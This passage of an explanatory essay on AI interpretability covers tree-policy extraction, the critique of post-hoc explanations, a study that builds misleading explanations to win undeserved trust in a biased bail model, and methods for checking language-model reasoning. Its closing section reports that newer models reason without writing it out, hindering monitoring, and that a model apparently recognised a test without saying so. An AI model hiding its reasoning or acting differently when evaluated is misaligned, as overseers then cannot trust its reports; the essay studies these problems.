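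The choice of inputs greatly affects a tree's size and performance. Garrido-Merchán used VIPER to extract trees for a game in which a player fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Trees that used the player's position relative to the objects had a median of 14 leaves and still worked on a 16-by-16 grid. Trees that used absolute coordinates had a median of 387 leaves, did poorly even on the original grid, and never succeeded on a grid of another size.

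The extracted trees can also be too large for anyone to read. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace which tests led a deep tree to an action, even though a person can't work through the tree unaided.

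Smaller trees for the same robot lose much more performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used another copying method and allowed at most 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as VIPER's tree had. Their half-cheetah tree scored 5,023, while the network it copied scored 8,898. On cart-pole, they could prune a tree to six leaves without losing performance. Their method removes the branches that the policy uses least, then restores any whose removal lowers the reward too much. Some rarely used branches are crucial, which is also why VIPER uses weights.

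### VIPER and its successors

Most recent work on tree policies focuses on trees small enough for people to read, and VIPER is no longer the best method at that size. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues train a small tree by reinforcement learning from the start instead of copying a network. Their method, SYMPOL, adapts the training procedure for networks to the yes-or-no tests of a tree. The table gives average scores over 25 test runs, where higher is better.

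| Policy | Cart-pole (maximum 500) | Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | Moon landing (200 counts as solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 |
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 |
| VIPER tree, depth 8 | 480 | −75 | −169 |
| DAgger-style tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 |

VIPER's weights make no clear difference here. VIPER's perfect cart-pole score in 2018 came from an easier version of the task that lasted 200 steps instead of 500. SYMPOL's trees are also small, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292 for the DAgger-style trees. But no tree in the table comes close to landing the spacecraft, so training the tree directly only narrows the gap.

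The same paper has an example of how reading a tree can reveal a flaw. A SYMPOL tree had learned to cross a room to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they found it mostly followed the wall and contained no test for the goal. They moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected. After they retrained it with random layouts, it learned to look for the goal.

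VIPER does better in other comparisons. Kohler and colleagues copied networks into about 40,000 small policies of several types. Q-DAgger was the best copying method on Atari games, though only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. VIPER's cost weights may matter most in games like Pong, where a few moments decide the result. On average, however, the small policies did not match their networks on Atari or on simulated robots, and none solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. On cart-pole, Garrido-Merchán found that VIPER trees beat rule lists by 76 points, but ordinary CART trees beat the rule lists by 79. That test used a substitute for VIPER's cost weights, so it is weak evidence about the weights.

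Copying a teacher can also, in principle, miss a smaller tree that performs almost as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a slippery maze in which the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth 4. A quite different policy takes 13.3 steps and fits in a tree of depth 2. A method that imitates the best policy is not designed to find the second one. Their program searches for the best tree of a given depth, and in one system with 1.5 million states it cut a tree from 236 internal nodes to 22 while losing less than 1% of the performance. Unlike VIPER, it needs a complete finite model of the system. *SPOT* (2025) likewise favors optimizing the tree for reward over relying on a teacher.

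Researchers have also extracted programs that are not trees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, published at almost the same time as VIPER, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for a short program that behaves like a trained network and used it to drive a simulated racing car. The programs had to be in a language designed for the purpose, which is no longer necessary because language models can write a controller in ordinary code. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model outscored a network trained for 20 million steps on three Atari games. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) gives a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code the source code of the environment. The agent works out the rules, writes a policy and improves it without human help.

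These methods don't need a network to copy, so they skip VIPER's first step, but the policies they produce still need to be verified. A policy that an agent writes could have a fault like the one in toy Pong, and good scores would not reveal it. Ordinary code, with its loops and helper functions, is also usually harder to verify than a tree, which a solver can treat as a finite set of inequalities. The newer comparisons mostly rank policies by reward and size, so they do not show whether any successor is better than VIPER at producing verifiable policies.

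## Whether these explanations justify trust

A guarantee about an explanation is useful to a doctor or a judge only if it helps her tell when to rely on the system. Sceptics doubt that explanations do this, because people can find one convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to an embarrassing episode in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many points without correcting for chance matches.

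The equivalent in AI is an untrained network with random settings. Méloux and colleagues say that several methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible-looking explanations of such networks. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against other accounts of what the network computes. Wong's stability rate meets the first demand, since it comes with a margin of error, but not the second. Anyone could calculate a correct stability rate for an untrained network, but it would be no reason to rely on the network.

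### Explaining a model or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop using explained black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Bastani's toy Pong tree illustrates the problem, because it had a fault that its network lacked.

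This argument applies to explanations that are substitute models. A stability rate instead describes how the classifier responds to one kind of change, and it can be accurate while leaving most of the model unexplained. Rudin also objects that partial explanations often omit too much to be useful. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps of the parts that influenced a network. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first would probably think the network had good reasons for its answer.

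Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

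A short model also makes it easier to know when to override it. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If the model had only three rules, a judge could see the omission and allow for it, which would make her trust in the model better justified.

The usual defense of post-hoc methods is that complex models perform better. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) briefly make this case in *How do I fool you?* They add that explaining single predictions helps someone who plans to review every decision, while explaining the whole model helps someone who has to approve it before it runs unsupervised. For images, the Penn results support the claim about performance, since Sum-of-Parts made nearly three times as many errors on ImageNet-S as its own backbone. Rudin maintains that researchers can build some interpretability into image models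 without losing accuracy, but You and colleagues did not achieve this on ImageNet-S.

Rudin has the better argument about bail or credit decisions, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful facts. Her argument is weaker for photographs, and her alternative has no obvious counterpart for systems that write text.

### Explanations that mislead

*How do I fool you?* is mostly about the dangers of post-hoc explanations. Himabindu Lakkaraju, then at Harvard, and Osbert Bastani, already at Penn, asked whether an explanation could match a model's outputs and still win undeserved trust in the model. Bastani had developed explanation methods himself.

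The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then built a model that the students were likely to reject, because it used race and gender and ignored the two preferred facts. The model was a set of if-then rules that people could read, and it was correct for 83% of the defendants in a held-out test.

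Next they produced three explanations, also sets of rules, that closely imitated this model. The standard measure of such an imitation is fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same output. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. The question was whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

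| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two preferred facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be chance. People's trust changed even though the model and its accuracy were the same for everyone, and even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The study treats the verdict of the students who read the model as correct. That is reasonable for a question of fairness, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have spotted the model's wrong predictions.

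High fidelity did not prevent this because facts about people are correlated. If everyone in one zip code is of one race and everyone in the next is of another, a model that uses race and an explanation that uses zip code will agree about every defendant. The explanation has perfect fidelity, but it is not faithful to how the model decides, and it would fail for anyone who moved from one zip code to the other. Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model therefore holds only if the explanation matches the model on every possible input, including those that never occur in the data.

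Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people judge an explanation by the features in it and by its fidelity. They prove that a misleading explanation then exists whenever

$$L(E,B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A \le \varepsilon_+ .$$

Here $L(E,B)$ is how often the best unrestricted explanation $E$ disagrees with the model $B$, and $\varepsilon_+$ is the most disagreement a user will tolerate. $\varepsilon_R$ is how often $B$ disagrees with the best model that omits the objectionable features and includes the desired ones. $\varepsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that second model must meet the same restrictions. If $L(E,B)$, $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_A$ are each 1%, the left side is 4%, so a misleading explanation exists that would satisfy a user who accepts 95% fidelity.

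An explanation can also create unwarranted distrust. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS's outputs with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary methods mislead by accident. The explanation that revealed the use of race had the highest fidelity, but it scored only 0.7 points above the most misleading one, a gap too small to have warned anybody. The six remaining students could also question the model through an interactive tool, which could show how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and such a tool helps only people who think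 to ask about race.

A stability rate might not reveal the problem either. Suppose an explanation selects the two preferred facts, and race is the only one of the other 35 that would reverse the prediction if added. The stability rate at radius 1 would still be 97%. A smoothing certificate is stricter because it has to cover every addition, including race.

Replacing the black box doesn't fully solve the problem. A court that adopted the most trusted explanation as its model would have a short set of rules that didn't mention race, but they would treat 98.2% of defendants exactly as the distrusted model did. Anyone who objected to how the original treated defendants would have little reason to prefer the replacement.

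### Whether people decide better

To find out whether an explanation makes trust more justified, researchers have to measure reliance separately for a system's right and wrong answers. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts 70% of both its right and wrong answers will accept 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates to 90%, she will accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. She trusts the system more but is no better at telling when it fails. A good explanation would lead her to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

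Wong's group has built two benchmarks that measure something else, namely how closely explanations match what experts look for. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, worked with specialists to define useful groups of features for six datasets from medicine, cosmology and psychology. In images of gallbladder surgery, for example, the useful groups are organs and other structures that surgeons have outlined. A proposed group of pixels $\hat g$ scores according to its overlap with the best-matching outline $g^*$:

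$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{g^*} \frac{|\hat g \cap g^*|}{|\hat g \cup g^*|}$$

The benchmark averages these scores over all the groups that contain a pixel, and then over all the pixels. The best score on the surgery images was only 0.46, achieved by treating the whole image as one group. Such a group scores the share of the image that the largest outlined structure fills, so the 0.46 reflects the size of that structure rather than the quality of the explanation. On the cosmology maps, the best method scored 0.559, barely above the 0.551 for random groups. These results support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that current methods are poor, but they also suggest that the score is a weak guide to explanation quality on some of the tasks.

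The successor, *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), covers explanations that language models write. In one example, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One explanation cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritize. The other scores higher because it cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate.

To calculate the score, another language model splits an explanation into separate claims and compares them with expert-approved criteria. Each claim gets 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match, or 0 for no match, and a claim with no basis in the patient's data also gets 0. An explanation with two full matches, one partial match and one invented claim would average 0.625.

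Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on seven tasks and found that accurate answers did not guarantee expert-like explanations. A language model drafted the criteria for judging the explanations, and the ten experts who reviewed them left about 90% unchanged, which could mean either that the drafts were good or that the experts deferred to them.

Both benchmarks measure whether an explanation is plausible to a specialist, not whether it is faithful. A language model might cite temperature and heart rate because medical texts do, even if something else determined its prediction. The misleading bail explanation would probably do well on such a test, since it contained exactly the facts the law students wanted. Havaldar and colleagues leave the effect on practitioners' decisions to future work. Jin and colleagues point to research in which inaccurate AI assistants made diagnoses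 worse, and suggest that explanations could help radiologists decide when to trust the model. Their benchmark can't test that idea because it doesn't involve radiologists making diagnoses.

Another Penn project did measure decisions. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds good strategies in records of past decisions and turns them into short tips. In randomized experiments, people managing a virtual kitchen performed significantly better with these tips than with simpler alternatives. They combined the tips with their own experience rather than following them blindly, and discovered further strategies.

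The experiments are good evidence that a short machine-learned rule can help people decide. They are only indirect evidence about explanations, because such a rule gives advice about the task and doesn't explain why a system gave an answer. They measured how well people played, so they don't show whether an explanation would help a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

### Language models and their written reasoning

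Wong's group tested its stability certificates on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The certificates are about whether the label changes, so they don't apply directly to a system that writes paragraphs. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ARES, which applies similar mathematics to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out.

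Their example is an algebra problem in which $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$. A language model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic error to get $5x = 9x - 20$, and concludes that $x = 5$. The last step follows from the one before, but is wrong because of the two earlier errors. A checker that assumes all the earlier steps are correct will accept it.

ARES uses a second language model, the entailment model, to estimate the probability that one set of statements implies another. It works through the chain in order and keeps each step as a premise for later ones with a probability equal to that step's estimate. It does this $N$ times and averages the results, so the score of step $k$ is

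$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{E}\big(C(\alpha^{(i)}),\, C_{n+k}\big).$$

$C_{n+k}$ is the step after $n$ starting statements and $k-1$ earlier steps. $C(\alpha^{(i)})$ is the set of statements kept in run $i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the entailment model's estimate. If a bad step has a probability of 0.2 and the next step follows only when the bad one is kept, the next step also scores 0.2, whereas the ordinary checker would have given it 1.

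The ARES guarantee comes from the same inequality as the guarantee for stability rates. For a chain of $m$ steps, every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $N \ge \ln(2m/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With ten steps, 265 runs are enough to keep every error to at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. But the "true value" is only the average that the entailment model would give over unlimited runs, so if that model is wrong about algebra, the ARES score will be wrong too, however many runs are used. ARES also needs someone else to check the starting statements. Weiqiu You and colleagues warn that it could create "false confidence" if it consistently misses some kinds of error.

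ARES's results were strongest on artificial puzzles that the researchers had designed to contain inherited errors, where its F1 score was 90.3%, nearly 28 points above the next-best method. F1 combines the share of errors a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its score stayed at 89% or higher on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

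ARES's advantage mostly disappeared on more natural reasoning. On one such dataset, it scored 0.708, against 0.699 for the checker that assumes earlier steps are correct. Weiqiu You and colleagues count ARES as the top method in five of eight settings, but by F1 it came first in only four and nearly tied in a fifth. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B as entailment models, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

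ARES examines only the text, so a sound chain of reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. A model could settle on "sepsis" because of an irrelevant detail in the record and then write a sound argument from temperature and heart rate. A reader who only needs to trust the conclusion can rely on a valid proof with true premises, however the model found it. But a diagnosis rarely follows from the record with certainty, and a doctor also wants to know whether the system will be right about the next patient. For that, she needs evidence about the process that produced the answer.

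Written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to that process. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

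This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside a network. According to Lindsey, it now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

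One of Anthropic's newer tools contrasts with Wong's approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn another's internal numbers into text, and a further model to rebuild the numbers from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the text isn't guaranteed to be faithful. There is still evidence that the tool is useful. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it produced signs that the model had recognized a test as a test without writing so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. AI agents equipped with the tool also did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, though that experiment didn't test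 human investigators.

Some researchers still hope for fuller explanations. Nick Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in even the largest models. He reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in versions with ordinary improvements to the design. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and knowing what single neurons respond to is still far from enough to explain a particular diagnosis.
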